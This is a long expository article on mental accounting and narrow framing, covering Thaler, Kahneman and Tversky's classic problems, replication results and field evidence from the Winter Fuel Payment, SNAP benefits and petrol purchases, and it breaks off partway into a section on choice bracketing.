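# Mental accounting and narrow framing: how separate internal budgets shape choice

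## Background: interchangeable money and consistent choice

Mental accounting is the practice of sorting money, costs and gains into separate groups, called mental accounts, and judging each one against its own reference point or limit. Examples include a household that keeps its food money apart from its holiday money and will not use one for the other, and an investor who is upset by a loss on one share in a year when the whole portfolio rose. A closely related habit is narrow framing, or judging a gamble by its own gains and losses, apart from the person's other wealth and risks. The economist Richard Thaler developed the theory of mental accounting in the 1980s and 1990s, in exchange with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and received the 2017 Nobel prize in economics partly for it.

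Both habits conflict with the standard economic assumption that money is fungible, or interchangeable. Under this assumption, a pound is worth the same wherever it came from and whatever its owner meant to do with it. *Advances in Research on Mental Accounting and Reason-Based Choice* (Kivetz, 1999) begins with a newspaper advertisement in which a brokerage firm offered readers fifty reasons to "steal $2,000 from yourself" by moving the money into an investment account. Moving your own money is not theft, so the slogan works only on readers who already treat invested money as different from their other money. Kivetz suggests that many people do, and that a person may spend $2,000 on luxuries more readily from a current account than from an equally accessible investment account.

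### One budget

The standard model of choice starts with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every combination of goods a person might have, with higher numbers for combinations the person prefers. The numbers record a consistent ranking and need not measure pleasure. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of something, and it usually falls as the person gets more. The budget constraint limits total spending to the money available.

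Suppose a woman has £100 a month for food and entertainment, and her utility from spending £f on food and £e on entertainment is 20√f + 10√e. Another pound spent on food then adds about 10/√f units of utility, and another pound spent on entertainment adds about 5/√e. If she splits the money equally, the last pound spent on food adds about 1.41 units and the last pound spent on entertainment only 0.71, so she gains by moving money from entertainment to food. She keeps gaining until she spends £80 on food and £20 on entertainment, when the last pound adds about 1.12 units in either use. With any number of goods, a person who divides a single budget as well as possible gets equal utility from the last pound spent on each good she buys, because otherwise she could gain by moving money between them.

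That common figure of 1.12 is the shadow price of her budget, the extra utility that one more pound would bring. It works like a price because it sets the utility that each pound she spends has to bring. A £1 item that brings less than 1.12 units of utility is a bad buy, whatever kind of item it is, because she could get more utility by spending the pound on something else.

Now suppose she keeps two envelopes, £64 for food and £36 for entertainment, and never moves money between them. Economists call a limit of this kind a category budget. She may spend the money within each envelope as well as possible, but there are now two shadow prices, 1.25 for food and 0.83 for entertainment, and she no longer weighs a pound spent on food against a pound spent on entertainment. Her total utility is 220, against 223.6 at the best split. With a single budget she could have reached 220 on £96.80, so keeping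 the envelopes separate costs her £3.20 a month.

The loss is small, although the limits are £16 away from the best split. It comes from where the limits are set, not from using envelopes. If she had put £80 in one and £20 in the other, she would have lost nothing until her prices or tastes changed. An observer who saw only her food shopping would find no fault with it either. To judge all her purchases together, economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which tests whether a set of purchases could have come from one utility function under one budget.

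### Choice under risk

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. A person calculates this by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The idea goes back to a 1738 essay by Daniel Bernoulli. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule its modern basis by deriving it from axioms about preference. One of these axioms is transitivity, which requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C.

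*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) illustrates Bernoulli's idea with a choice between $800 for sure and an 85% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $850 on average, yet a large majority of people take the $800. Bernoulli explained this kind of choice by proposing that utility rises more and more slowly with money. If, for simplicity, the utility of a prize is its square root, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.85 × 31.6, or about 26.9, while the sure $800 has a utility of 28.3. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Here it is 26.9 squared, about $722, so anyone with this utility function should prefer any larger sure sum to the gamble.

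Certainty equivalents vary from person to person, and a cautious one is no mistake. First-order stochastic dominance is a much less forgiving standard. One gamble dominates another in this sense if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as good a chance of ending up with that sum or more, and for some sum a better chance. Kahneman and Tversky offered 86 people these two gambles:

- E: a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760
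- F: a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750

F dominates E, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing E for someone who prefers more money to less. All 86 people chose F. People rarely make this mistake when they see the two gambles side by side. They are more likely to make it when a gamble like E is split into several connected choices and they make each one as if the others did not exist, which is called narrow bracketing.

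### Gains, losses and the reference point

The square-root calculation above treated the prize as if it were all the money the person had. In the standard model, utility depends on total wealth, which changes the answer a good deal. Someone with $50,000 in the bank and a square-root utility for total wealth would value the 85% chance of $1,000 at about $849, and so should turn down the sure $800. Most people take it, so a gentle curve in the utility of wealth is a poor explanation of their choice.

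Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, published in 1979, is that people attach value to changes in wealth. (The theory also covers how people weigh probabilities, which matters less for mental accounts.) Its value function measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's present position. Sensitivity diminishes with distance from that point, so the difference between gaining $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between gaining $1,100 and $1,200, and the same goes for losses. This makes people cautious when choosing between gains but willing to take risks to avoid a certain loss. For example, most people would rather face an 85% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $800 for certain, although the gamble is worse on average.

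The function is also considerably steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's samples, most undergraduates would not risk losing $10 on a fair coin toss unless they could win at least $30.

Choices then depend heavily on where the reference point lies, and a change of wording can move it. Kahneman and Tversky described a disease that threatens 600 lives. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% of respondents chose the certain option. A second group read about the same two programmes but was told that 400 people would die under the certain option, and only 22% chose it. This violates invariance, the requirement that preferences not depend on the description of the options. Kahneman and Tversky regard invariance and dominance as the two principles that every theory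 of rational choice shares.

The evidence for the value function has largely been replicated. According to Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, researchers repeated the 1979 experiments with 4,098 respondents in several countries and reproduced 90% of the contrasts that directly test prospect theory.

### The jacket and the calculator

A mental account has its own reference point, which can affect whether people will travel to save $5. Tversky and Kahneman first published a shopping problem that shows this effect in 1981. In the 1984 version, a shopper is buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15. The salesman mentions that the calculator is on sale for $10 at another branch, 20 minutes' drive away. Of 88 people, 68% said they would make the trip. Another 93 people read the problem with the prices swapped: the jacket cost $15 and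 the calculator cost $125, or $120 at the other branch. Only 29% of them said they would go.

Someone with a single budget cannot give different answers to these questions. In both versions the shopper buys the same two things and pays $140 without the trip or $135 with it, so the only question is whether saving $5 is worth 20 minutes of driving. The shadow price of the budget determines what $5 is worth, regardless of the calculator's price. A busy person might stay put both times, and a poorer one might drive both times. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 39 in every 100 people (68 minus 29) would have driven for the cheap calculator and stayed put for the expensive one.

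To explain the pattern, Kahneman and Tversky distinguish three accounts in which the shopper might enter the saving.

| Account | What the shopper counts | $15 calculator | $125 calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Only the difference between the two options | A gain of $5 | A gain of $5 |
| Topical | The purchase in question | Price falls from $15 to $10 | Price falls from $125 to $120 |
| Comprehensive | Wider spending, such as the month's expenses | Month's spending falls by $5 | Month's spending falls by $5 |

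The two versions are the same in a minimal or comprehensive account and differ only in a topical one, so the gap between 68% and 29% is evidence that people use topical accounts. Diminishing sensitivity explains the direction of the gap. If the pain of paying a price grows with its square root, cutting $15 to $10 removes 0.71 units of pain and cutting $125 to $120 removes 0.23, so the same $5 counts for about three times as much on the cheaper item. The effect depends on posting, which means assigning an expense to a particular account. Once shoppers have posted the saving to the calculator, they no longer consider the price of the jacket.

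The inconsistency in this problem comes from a reference level that shifts with the topic. Narrowness alone does not explain it, because the minimal account is the narrowest of the three and leads to no inconsistency here.

Kahneman and Tversky also cite earlier research showing that the spread of a product's prices across a city's stores is roughly proportional to its average price. They infer that shoppers hardly try harder to save $15 on a $150 purchase than to save $5 on a $50 one, because otherwise their searching would have narrowed the spread on expensive goods. This evidence is suggestive, but people also buy expensive goods less often, and a shopper who finds a cheap store for something bought once a decade has little chance to use the knowledge again.

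*Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated this experiment along with 27 other published findings, using samples from 36 countries and territories. In the pooled sample of 7,228 people, 49% would travel for the discount on the cheap item and 32% for the discount on the costly one, according to FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the entry for the original study in a catalogue of replications. The effect appeared again but was a good deal smaller. The odds of making the trip were about twice as high for the cheap item, compared with about five times as high in the 1984 figures.

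In a later study, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman (2025) gave 17 problems from Thaler's work to American volunteers online. They found support for 11, mixed support for three and none for the other three. The calculator problem was one of the failures. 11% would drive to save $5 on the $15 item and 7% on the $125 item, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. The reason may be that participants saw the original dollar amounts, which inflation had made less valuable. Miccoli and Reips (2025), in *Exact Versus Conceptual Replication*, put the value of a 1984 dollar at about $2.62 in 2021 money, so the $5 saving was worth well under half of what it once was. When hardly anyone will drive 20 minutes for $5, the price of the calculator can make little difference. Miccoli and Reips found that raising the sums strengthened the effect in a different problem, about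 a lost theatre ticket. The larger study by Klein and colleagues deserves more weight, but the 39-point gap in the original is not a safe guide to how many people behave this way.

Kahneman and Tversky are cautious about calling this behaviour a mistake. Saving a third of the price may be more enjoyable than saving 4% of it. If that enjoyment is a legitimate thing to want, the two versions of the problem differ in substance, and a person may answer them differently without being inconsistent. However, Kahneman and Tversky add that such pleasures may not survive reflection. A shopper who is pleased to have saved $5 on a $15 item may be less pleased when she realises that she would not have made the same effort to save $10 on a $200 one.

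If this defence counts every feeling about a bargain as a further good in the utility function, however, almost any pattern of spending will fit some utility function, and calling a person consistent means very little. If such feelings do not count, then many people treat a pound as worth more in one place than in another, which raises two questions. The first is whether keeping separate accounts loses them only a few pounds a month, as with the envelopes, or exposes them to a sure loss to anyone who learns how they divide their money. The second is whether a person who chooses sensibly inside each account, but trades money against time or pleasure at a different rate in each, is still pursuing one goal.

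## How mental accounts work, and the evidence that money does not move freely between them

Mental accounting is a kind of bookkeeping that people do mostly in their heads. Heath and Soll (1996), in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, found that consumers set budgets for categories such as entertainment and track their expenses against them. To track an expense, a person has to notice it and then assign it to a category. If she misses either step, she has less money but her budgets don't reflect the expense.

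Suppose the woman with £36 a month for entertainment gives up her envelopes and keeps the limits in her head. Early in the month she pays £30 for a concert. She notices the expense, counts it as entertainment and has £6 left in that account. When a friend suggests a £12 film, she says no, although most of her food money is unspent and she would enjoy the film more than the last £12 of groceries. At the end of the month she closes the account and starts again with £36. If the concert had been a week earlier, it would have counted against the previous month, when she had entertainment money to spare, and she would have gone to both.

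The length of the period therefore matters as well as the size of the limit. In a 1999 survey of the field, *Mental Accounting Matters*, Thaler reports that most of the MBA students Heath and Soll questioned had weekly budgets for food and entertainment and monthly ones for clothes. People set these limits before they know what they will want to buy, so they earmark too much for some categories and too little for others. A generous budget leads to overspending, but Heath and Soll's studies showed that a budget can also make people buy too little of something they would enjoy. Some people set a low limit on purpose, for self-control, but a bad forecast has the same effect.

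People leave many small expenses out of their mental accounts. Firms keep a petty-cash box for sums too small to be worth recording, and Thaler suggests that people treat a coffee or a workplace lunch similarly. A £3 coffee on each of 230 working days costs £690 a year. That is more than the woman's entertainment budget of £432, yet she may never count it against any limit.

Large expenses can also escape mental budgets if they are unusual enough. In *The Exception Is the Rule*, Sussman and Alter (2012) found across seven studies that people budget fairly well for ordinary purchases but underestimate their spending on exceptional ones, such as electronics and celebrations, and overspend on each one. They attribute this to accounts that are too narrow. Someone who buys a wedding present in May and a new phone in June may treat each as a one-off, although some exceptional purchase comes up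 nearly every month.

### Lost tickets and sunk costs

The mental account to which people assign a loss affects how they respond to it. Kahneman and Tversky asked 200 people to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost their $10 ticket to the play. Only 46% said they would buy another. Another 183 people imagined that they had lost a $10 note on the way to the theatre, before buying a ticket, and 88% of them said they would still pay $10 to see the play.

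Everyone in both groups is $10 poorer, has no ticket and faces the same price, so neither income nor interest in the play explains the gap. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people charge the lost ticket to their mental account for the play, which now seems to cost $20, but do not connect the lost note with the play.

When the same people answered both versions, they were more willing to replace the lost ticket if they had first considered the lost note. Considering the lost ticket first did not make them less willing to buy a ticket after losing a note. Kahneman and Tversky infer that the comparison helped people see a lost ticket as lost cash. This is some evidence that the original answers were a mistake, since a person with a settled objection to paying $20 for a play would have had no reason to change her mind.

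A ticket that its owner has paid for but not yet used leaves a mental account open. Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost and advise people to ignore it. In one of Thaler's examples, a family has paid $40 for tickets to a basketball game 60 miles away. They drive to the game through a snowstorm, but would have stayed at home if the tickets had been free. Thaler's explanation is that they opened an account with a $40 cost when they bought the tickets and expected to close it by enjoying the game. If they stayed at home, they would have to close it at a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains. They drive to avoid that loss, even though the drive recovers none of the $40.

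The effect seems to wear off. Thaler's survey describes an experiment in which a campus theatre sold season tickets at full price to some buyers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the autumn, but by the spring the groups no longer differed. Because the discounts were random, the full-price buyers cannot simply have been keener on theatre. Thaler also cites a health club whose members paid twice a year. They came most often in the month when they paid and less often afterwards. This is weaker evidence for open accounts, because a bill also reminds people that they belong to a gym.

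### Accounts for wealth and income

According to Thaler, people sort their spending into budgets, their wealth into accounts such as cash, savings and pension, and their income into types such as salary and windfall. If people treated money as interchangeable, these labels would not affect how they spend it. Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, gives the example of a man who admires a $125 cashmere sweater but decides that it is too extravagant. Later that month his wife gives it to him for his birthday, and he is delighted, although the couple have only joint bank accounts. The sweater was paid for with the same money he would have used to buy it himself, but the money was spent on a gift rather than on clothing.

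In standard theory, a person who becomes £1,000 richer will raise her spending by the same amount wherever the money is held. Thaler argues that people spend most of an increase in their current income, less of an increase in their savings and hardly any of an increase in their pension. Pensions are a poor test of mental accounting, because the law or the scheme's rules often keep savers from touching the money before a certain age, which would produce the same behaviour.

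Another of Thaler's 1985 examples avoids that difficulty. A couple have saved $15,000 towards a holiday home they hope to buy in five years, and the money earns 10% a year. They then borrow $11,000 at 15% over three years to buy a car. If they had taken the $11,000 from their savings and paid the loan instalments into the savings account instead, they would have about $1,100 more after three years. They could have used their savings but chose to borrow. They may have doubted that they would pay the money back, and so accepted losing the $1,100 to keep their holiday home savings intact.

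Income labels matter most for windfalls. Milkman and Beshears (2009), in *Mental accounting*, compared the same customers' orders from an online grocer with and without a $10 coupon. Customers spent $1.59 more when they redeemed the coupon, mostly on groceries they did not usually buy. Ten dollars adds a negligible amount to anyone's lifetime wealth, so the standard theory implies almost no change in spending. People seem to have treated the $10 as extra grocery money and spent part of it on treats. However, customers may have been more inclined to use the coupon when they were already planning an unusual meal.

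### Separating a budget from poverty and boredom

Someone who turns down a second night out in one week may have used up her entertainment budget. But she may also be cutting back because she feels poorer, which economists call an income effect, or because she has had enough of going out, which they call satiation. Income effects and satiation are both consistent with a single budget, so any test for mental accounts has to rule them out.

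Heath and Soll asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket at the weekend after various events earlier in the week.

| Earlier in the week | Poorer by $50 | Has already been out | Has charged $50 to entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid $50 for a basketball game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid a $50 parking fine | Yes | No | No |
| Went to the game free | No | Yes | No |

People were less willing to buy the theatre ticket after paying for the game than after paying the fine. Both payments left them $50 poorer, but only the game was charged to the entertainment budget. Satiation does not explain the difference, because the free game did not put them off to the same extent.

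Heath and Soll also found that budgets had a larger effect on purchases that were highly typical of their category. This fits the idea that people have to assign an expense to a category before it counts against the budget, because a cinema ticket is easier to classify as entertainment than a magazine bought for a train journey. An income effect would not follow this pattern, since $50 spent on an untypical purchase reduces a person's money by as much as $50 spent on a typical one.

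The weakness of these studies is that people answered questions about imaginary spending. When a researcher mentions a basketball game and then immediately asks about a play, the connection between them is hard to miss. Evidence on real purchases has to show that people still make such connections without prompting.

### Money with a label

Abeler and Marklein (2017), in *Fungibility, Labels, and Consumption*, tested this in a restaurant. Some diners received a voucher for drinks and others a voucher towards the whole bill. A diner who was going to spend more on drinks than the voucher was worth should treat the two vouchers the same, because the drinks voucher frees other money for food. But diners with the drinks voucher spent more on drinks than those with the general one. The gap was too large for the few who would otherwise have spent less on drinks than the voucher was worth to explain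 it.

Abeler and Marklein call their field evidence "suggestive" and rely more on a laboratory experiment, in which students divided a budget between two notional goods and earned money according to how well they chose. The experimenters set each good's value, so private tastes could not explain why many students changed their choices when part of the budget carried a label. The 2010 version of *Fungibility, Labels, and Consumption* reports that students with lower cognitive ability changed their choices more often, which suggests that at least some of the effect comes from difficulty with the calculation.

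In the master's thesis *The Effects of Labeling on Consumption Behavior*, Verhoef (2010) objects that the field experiment took place in a wine restaurant, with an unusual clientele, and that the laboratory sample left out economics students. Both points limit how far the size of the effect generalises. But the choice of restaurant has an advantage, because guests there are likely to spend more on drinks than a voucher covers, which makes a drinks voucher close to cash.

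The British government has in effect run a much larger experiment with its Winter Fuel Payment, a cash sum that older households may spend on anything. In the 2000s it was worth £250 in most years to a household whose oldest member was between 60 and 79. *Cash by Any Other Name?* (Beatty, Blow and colleagues, 2014) uses national survey data from 2000 to 2008 to compare households just above the qualifying age with households just below it. This method is called regression discontinuity. If nothing else changes abruptly at 60, a sudden jump in fuel spending at that age must come from the payment.

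Part of any jump in fuel spending could be an income effect, since people with more money use a little more heating. Beatty and colleagues estimated that households would spend about 3% of an extra £250 of ordinary income on fuel, or £7.50. But households spent about 47% of the Winter Fuel Payment on fuel, or nearly £118.

In slides for an earlier version with the same title, Beatty, Blow and colleagues (2011) show how they calculated such a figure. Comparing households with the same total spending, they estimated that the share spent on fuel jumped by 0.58 percentage points. On total spending of £16,250, including the £250 payment, that is £94, or 38% of the payment. Adding the 3% that households would have spent on fuel anyway gives 41%. In the 2014 version, the jump was 0.69 points, which raised the total to 47%.

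Each tenth of a percentage point in the jump moves the final figure by about 6.5 percentage points, so 47% is a rough estimate, though still far above 3%. The survey recorded age only in whole years, and about half of the 60-year-olds whom Beatty and colleagues counted as recipients had not yet qualified, which probably made the estimate too low. However, if this error had lowered the estimate, leaving out the 60-year-olds should have raised it, and instead it fell slightly.

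The label may also affect larger decisions about heating. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Changing the name of the Winter Fuel Payment*, University of Stirling researchers found that recipients were up to 62% less likely than similar households to install equipment such as solar panels, but no less likely to buy a new kitchen or car. The researchers explain this by saying that people take the name as a reason to buy fuel. The result is surprising and calls for caution, because few British homes had solar panels at the time and a large percentage change could reflect decisions by a small number of households.

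### Food stamps

Beatty and colleagues judged that the most convincing studies of food stamps at the time had found no such effect. Food stamps, now the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), give poor American households a monthly sum that they can spend only on groceries. For most of these households, the restriction should make no difference. A family that spends $500 a month on food and receives $200 in benefits can use the benefits to buy $200 of its usual groceries and spend the $200 this frees on anything.

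Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, came to a different conclusion using the purchases of nearly half a million regular customers of an American grocery chain between 2006 and 2012. They found that households spent 50 to 60 cents of each dollar of benefits on additional food, compared with at most 10 cents of each extra dollar of cash. The family with $200 in benefits would therefore buy $100 to $120 of additional food, but $20 or less if the money came as cash. The pattern held for households that were already spending more on food before they joined the programme than they would receive in benefits.

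Hastings and Shapiro used swings in the price of petrol to estimate the effect of cash. When petrol prices rose, these households had less left for everything else, but they hardly cut their grocery spending. If people have a separate petrol budget, this method may understate how much they would respond to a pay rise. But the conclusion does not depend on this method, because Hastings and Shapiro also cite two earlier studies, based on cash income, in which the figure for comparable households was between 7 and 10 cents.

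Earlier research on food stamp benefits was much less precise. Hastings and Shapiro report that Hoynes and Schanzenbach studied the introduction of food stamps and estimated that households increased food spending by 16 to 32 cents for each dollar of benefits. The margins of error were wide enough that the true figure could have been the same as for cash. An older study of Puerto Rico, where the government replaced food stamps with cash, found no change in food spending, though other researchers have questioned its validity. A study of a 2013 benefit cut, using shop records, put the figure at about 30 cents. The direction of the effect is now fairly certain for households like those in the 2018 study, but its size is less certain.

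More recent evidence comes from the emergency benefits the American government paid during the COVID-19 pandemic. Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?* summarises an analysis in which recipients spent about $150 a month more on food at home, roughly 50 cents of each extra dollar, and showed little sign of spending more on other things. This is close to the 2018 result. But restaurants were often shut and people were eating at home more than usual, so this was an unusual time to measure demand for groceries.

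### Other reasons for spending a benefit as labelled

An alternative explanation is that people who cannot borrow may spend a benefit on whatever it covers because they have no other money. Hastings and Shapiro tested a version of this in which households are impatient and run short towards the end of each month. It could not explain the results, because even at the start of the month households wanted to spend more on food than the benefits covered. In the restaurant, both kinds of voucher eased a diner's finances, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the extra drinks.

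Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation for the effect of the Winter Fuel Payment, which arrives in November or December, when heating costs are high. A pensioner who could not afford more heating might turn it up when the money arrives, whatever the payment is called. Beatty and colleagues compared households with the same total spending, which removes much of this problem, but they acknowledge that the timing may have strengthened the effect of the name.

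Another possible explanation is that needs change at 60, since a man who retires then may be at home all day and use more heating. To limit this problem, Beatty and colleagues studied only single men and couples in which the man was older, because men could not draw the state pension until 65. Men's employment did not drop suddenly at 60. Fuel's share of spending also did not jump at that age between 1988 and 1996, before the payment existed, even though poorer people could already claim another benefit at 60 without looking for work.

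Needs change around food stamps too, because families often join the programme after losing a job or having a child. Hastings and Shapiro dealt with this in three ways:

- They followed households' spending before and after they joined, and checked whether it was already changing.
- They used the timing of exits. Officials recheck eligibility at regular intervals, so many households leave after a multiple of six months, whether or not their circumstances have changed at that moment.
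- They used increases in benefits that came from changes in the law in 2008 and 2009.

All three methods gave an effect of 50 to 60 cents in the dollar. Changed needs are unlikely to have produced the same answer each time. A weakness of the first two methods is that a household might move its grocery shopping to this chain when it joins the programme. But Hastings and Shapiro found in national data that joining had little connection with where people shopped.

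They also found that after joining, households bought fewer of the store's own cheap brands and used fewer coupons, but only for groceries that the benefits covered. A family that simply felt richer would have become less careful when buying shampoo as well. In interviews at a food pantry, people often gave different answers when asked how they would spend additional benefits and how they would spend additional cash.

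Even a mild reluctance to move money between accounts can have a large effect on behaviour. Hastings and Shapiro fitted a model in which households dislike departing from a default level of food spending that rises with their benefits. They estimated that a household would give up 0.84% of its monthly consumption to avoid the discomfort of a $100 departure, or about $17 for a household that consumes $2,000 a month.

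Labels can evidently influence spending, but the results for child benefits are more mixed. Verhoef reports a Dutch study by Kooreman in which families with one young child spent about 11 cents of each extra guilder of child benefit on children's clothing, but only 1 cent of each extra guilder of other income. Governments usually pay child benefit to the mother, who may have different priorities from the father, so who receives the money may matter more than what the government calls it. Among single mothers, where this explanation cannot apply, Kooreman found an effect in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Beatty and colleagues add that a British study found parents spending additional child benefit disproportionately on goods for adults, and that a study in Slovakia found no effect of the label. The choice of recipient cannot explain their own result, because the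 payment at 60 went to the man in every couple they studied, and single men also responded to it.

### Petrol

In all these cases somebody else attached the label, but petrol purchases allow a test of budgets that people set for themselves. In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, Hastings and Shapiro (2013) examined how drivers choose between regular petrol and the more expensive midgrade and premium, which most cars do not need.

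Suppose a driver needs a fixed amount of petrol and pays $3.00 a gallon for regular or $3.20 for premium. If both prices rise by $1, premium still costs 20 cents more. Whichever grade he buys, he has as much money left for other things as he would if prices had stayed the same and his income had fallen by $1 for each gallon he needs. With a single budget, he should therefore choose the same grade in both cases.

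Hastings and Shapiro's main data covered 10.5 million petrol purchases by 61,494 households from 2006 to 2009. A typical American household used 1,183 gallons a year, so a price rise of $1 a gallon was equivalent to losing about $1,200 of income. Such a rise increased the share of purchases that were regular grade by 1.4 percentage points. Judging from differences between richer and poorer households, a $1,000 loss of income would have increased it by less than 0.1 points. In their statistical model, higher petrol prices increased the value that households placed on saving a dollar at the pump 15 times as much as an equal loss of other income did.

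Between January and June 2008, the price of petrol rose from $2.98 to $4.10 and the share of regular rose from 80.2% to 81.6%. For an income effect to explain that change, the typical household would have had to lose almost $100,000. In the second half of the year, the financial crisis worsened and many households got poorer. Households cut back on cars and other shopping, but petrol became cheap again and some of those getting poorer switched to premium. The share of regular fell by almost 4 percentage points.

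Changed needs do not explain the shift to regular petrol well. People drive more economical cars when petrol is expensive, but Hastings and Shapiro calculate that this would raise the share of regular by only 0.03 points for each $1 increase in price. If drivers had learned while prices were high that their cars run perfectly well on regular, they would have kept buying it when prices fell. Satiation is also implausible, since drivers have no reason to tire of premium just when its price goes up.

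To test whether drivers were short of cash and saving wherever they could, Hastings and Shapiro looked at the same shoppers' purchases of orange juice and milk. Poorer households bought cheaper brands, but higher petrol prices did not lead people to switch to them. People economised only on petrol, which separate budgets would explain and a general shortage of cash would not.

The calculator problem suggests the opposite result. If people judge a saving in proportion to the price, the extra 20 cents for premium should matter less to them when petrol costs $4 than when it costs $2, so more of them should buy premium at the higher price. In practice, fewer did. Drivers' concern about their total petrol bill seems to have outweighed any tendency to think in proportions. A model with a petrol budget fitted the data best, but Hastings and Shapiro found that models based on loss aversion, or on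 how much attention the price attracts, could do almost as well with looser assumptions. The evidence that people don't treat their money as a single budget is therefore stronger than the evidence that they keep a separate budget for petrol.

The pattern is also far from universal. In the *Online Appendix* to the petrol study, Hastings and Shapiro (2013) report that 59% of households bought regular more often when its price was high. The other 41% did not. Because 80% of purchases were already regular, many households had little room to switch.

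Money does leave the petrol budget. *The Response of Consumer Spending to Changes in Gasoline Prices* (Gelman, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2023) used individuals' transaction records from the sharp fall in petrol prices in 2014. It estimated that people spend roughly all of a lasting, unexpected gain in income, so cheaper petrol meant more spending on other things. The 2008 figures are compatible with this. If 4% of buyers switched to a grade that cost 20 cents more, the average cost per gallon rose by less than a cent, while the price of petrol fell by about two dollars. Drivers had nearly all of that saving left for other uses. But they were more willing to pay 20 cents extra for premium than a few months earlier, when their incomes were higher, and they were no less careful about the price of milk.

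## Narrow bracketing: making connected choices one at a time

Besides dividing their money into mental accounts, people can divide their decisions, making each one as if the others did not exist. They can lose money this way even if they keep no budgets. In 1999 Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Matthew Rabin introduced the term choice bracketing for the way a person groups choices and considers each group as a whole. The Behavioral Scientist's *Choice bracketing* illustrates the idea with dessert. Deciding whether to have dessert tonight is narrow bracketing, while deciding how many desserts to have this month is broad bracketing. One dessert looks harmless, so a person who decides night by night may eat thirty in a month without ever having chosen to eat that many. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin also described circumstances in which narrow bracketing may work better.

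### Three kinds of bracketing

Suppose a person picks x₁ from a set of options B₁ and x₂ from a set B₂, and ends up with the sum of the two. Her utility function is u. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, define three ways in which she might choose:

- A broad bracketer picks the pair that maximises u(x₁ + x₂).
- A narrow bracketer picks the x₁ that maximises u(x₁) and, separately, the x₂ that maximises u(x₂).
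- A partial-narrow bracketer picks the pair that maximises α[u(x₁) + u(x₂)] + (1 − α)u(x₁ + x₂), where α is a number between 0 and 1.

A partial-narrow bracketer cares about the total but also about how each choice looks by itself. She chooses like a broad bracketer if α is 0 and like a narrow one if α is 1. When the options are gambles, expected utility replaces u.

A shopping task from Ellis and Freeman's experiments shows how the results differ. Participants bought imaginary apples and oranges, and their pay in dollars was 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)². The task was like visiting two shops. At one, a participant had 30 tokens and each piece of fruit cost 3. At the other, she had 24 tokens, and apples cost 3 and oranges cost 2. She could not carry tokens between shops.

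| | Shop with equal prices | Shop with cheap oranges | Total | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketer | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 4 apples, 6 oranges | 9 apples, 11 oranges | $15.96 |
| Broad bracketer | 10 apples | 12 oranges | 10 apples, 12 oranges | $17.56 |

The formula rewards a mixture, so the narrow bracketer buys a mixture at each shop. The broad bracketer realises that only the total has to be mixed. Buying an apple means giving up one orange at the shop with equal prices and one and a half oranges at the other, so she buys apples at the first shop and oranges at the second. She ends up with one more apple and one more orange than the narrow bracketer. The narrow bracketer's choice is therefore dominated, and would be worse than hers under any formula that paid more for more fruit.

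Bracketing makes no difference if utility is additive, meaning that u(x₁ + x₂) always equals u(x₁) + u(x₂). For example, if a shopper's pay rose by exactly a dollar for every fruit she bought, buying as much fruit as possible at each shop would also give her the largest total. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) prove that, under some technical conditions, narrow and broad bracketers always make the same choices only if utility is additive.

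Narrow bracketing differs from keeping a category budget. A category budget groups goods by kind, so £64 a month for food covers food from every shop. A bracket contains whatever a person decides on at one time, and the same good can appear in several brackets, as apples and oranges do here. Ellis and Freeman explain that someone with category budgets breaks a large decision into smaller ones, while a narrow bracketer fails to combine small decisions into a large one.

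The woman who turned down a £12 film because she had already paid for a concert let one purchase count against another, as people with budgets do. If she had bracketed narrowly, she would have considered only whether the film was worth £12. A person can budget and bracket narrowly at the same time, for instance by setting a new food budget on every shopping trip instead of one for the month.

### A gain and a loss

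The best-known evidence of narrow bracketing comes from a pair of decisions that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to read both before answering either:

- Choose between A, a sure gain of $240, and B, a 25% chance to gain $1,000.
- Choose between C, a sure loss of $750, and D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

The stakes were imaginary, and 73% of people chose A and D. Together, these are equivalent to the earlier gamble E, a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760 ($240 − $1,000 = −$760). B and C together are equivalent to gamble F, which has the same probabilities but is $10 better in each outcome. Most people therefore chose a dominated combination, although nobody chose E over F when the two were presented together.

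Prospect theory explains why people go wrong when they make the decisions separately. Suppose the pleasure of a gain and the pain of a loss both grow with the square root of the amount. The sure $240 is worth 15.5 units and the 25% chance of $1,000 is worth 7.9 (0.25 × 31.6), so A looks better. The sure loss of $750 causes 27.4 units of pain and the 75% chance of losing $1,000 causes 23.7 (0.75 × 31.6), so D looks better. Loss aversion does not change the preference for D, because it multiplies the pain of C and D by the same factor.

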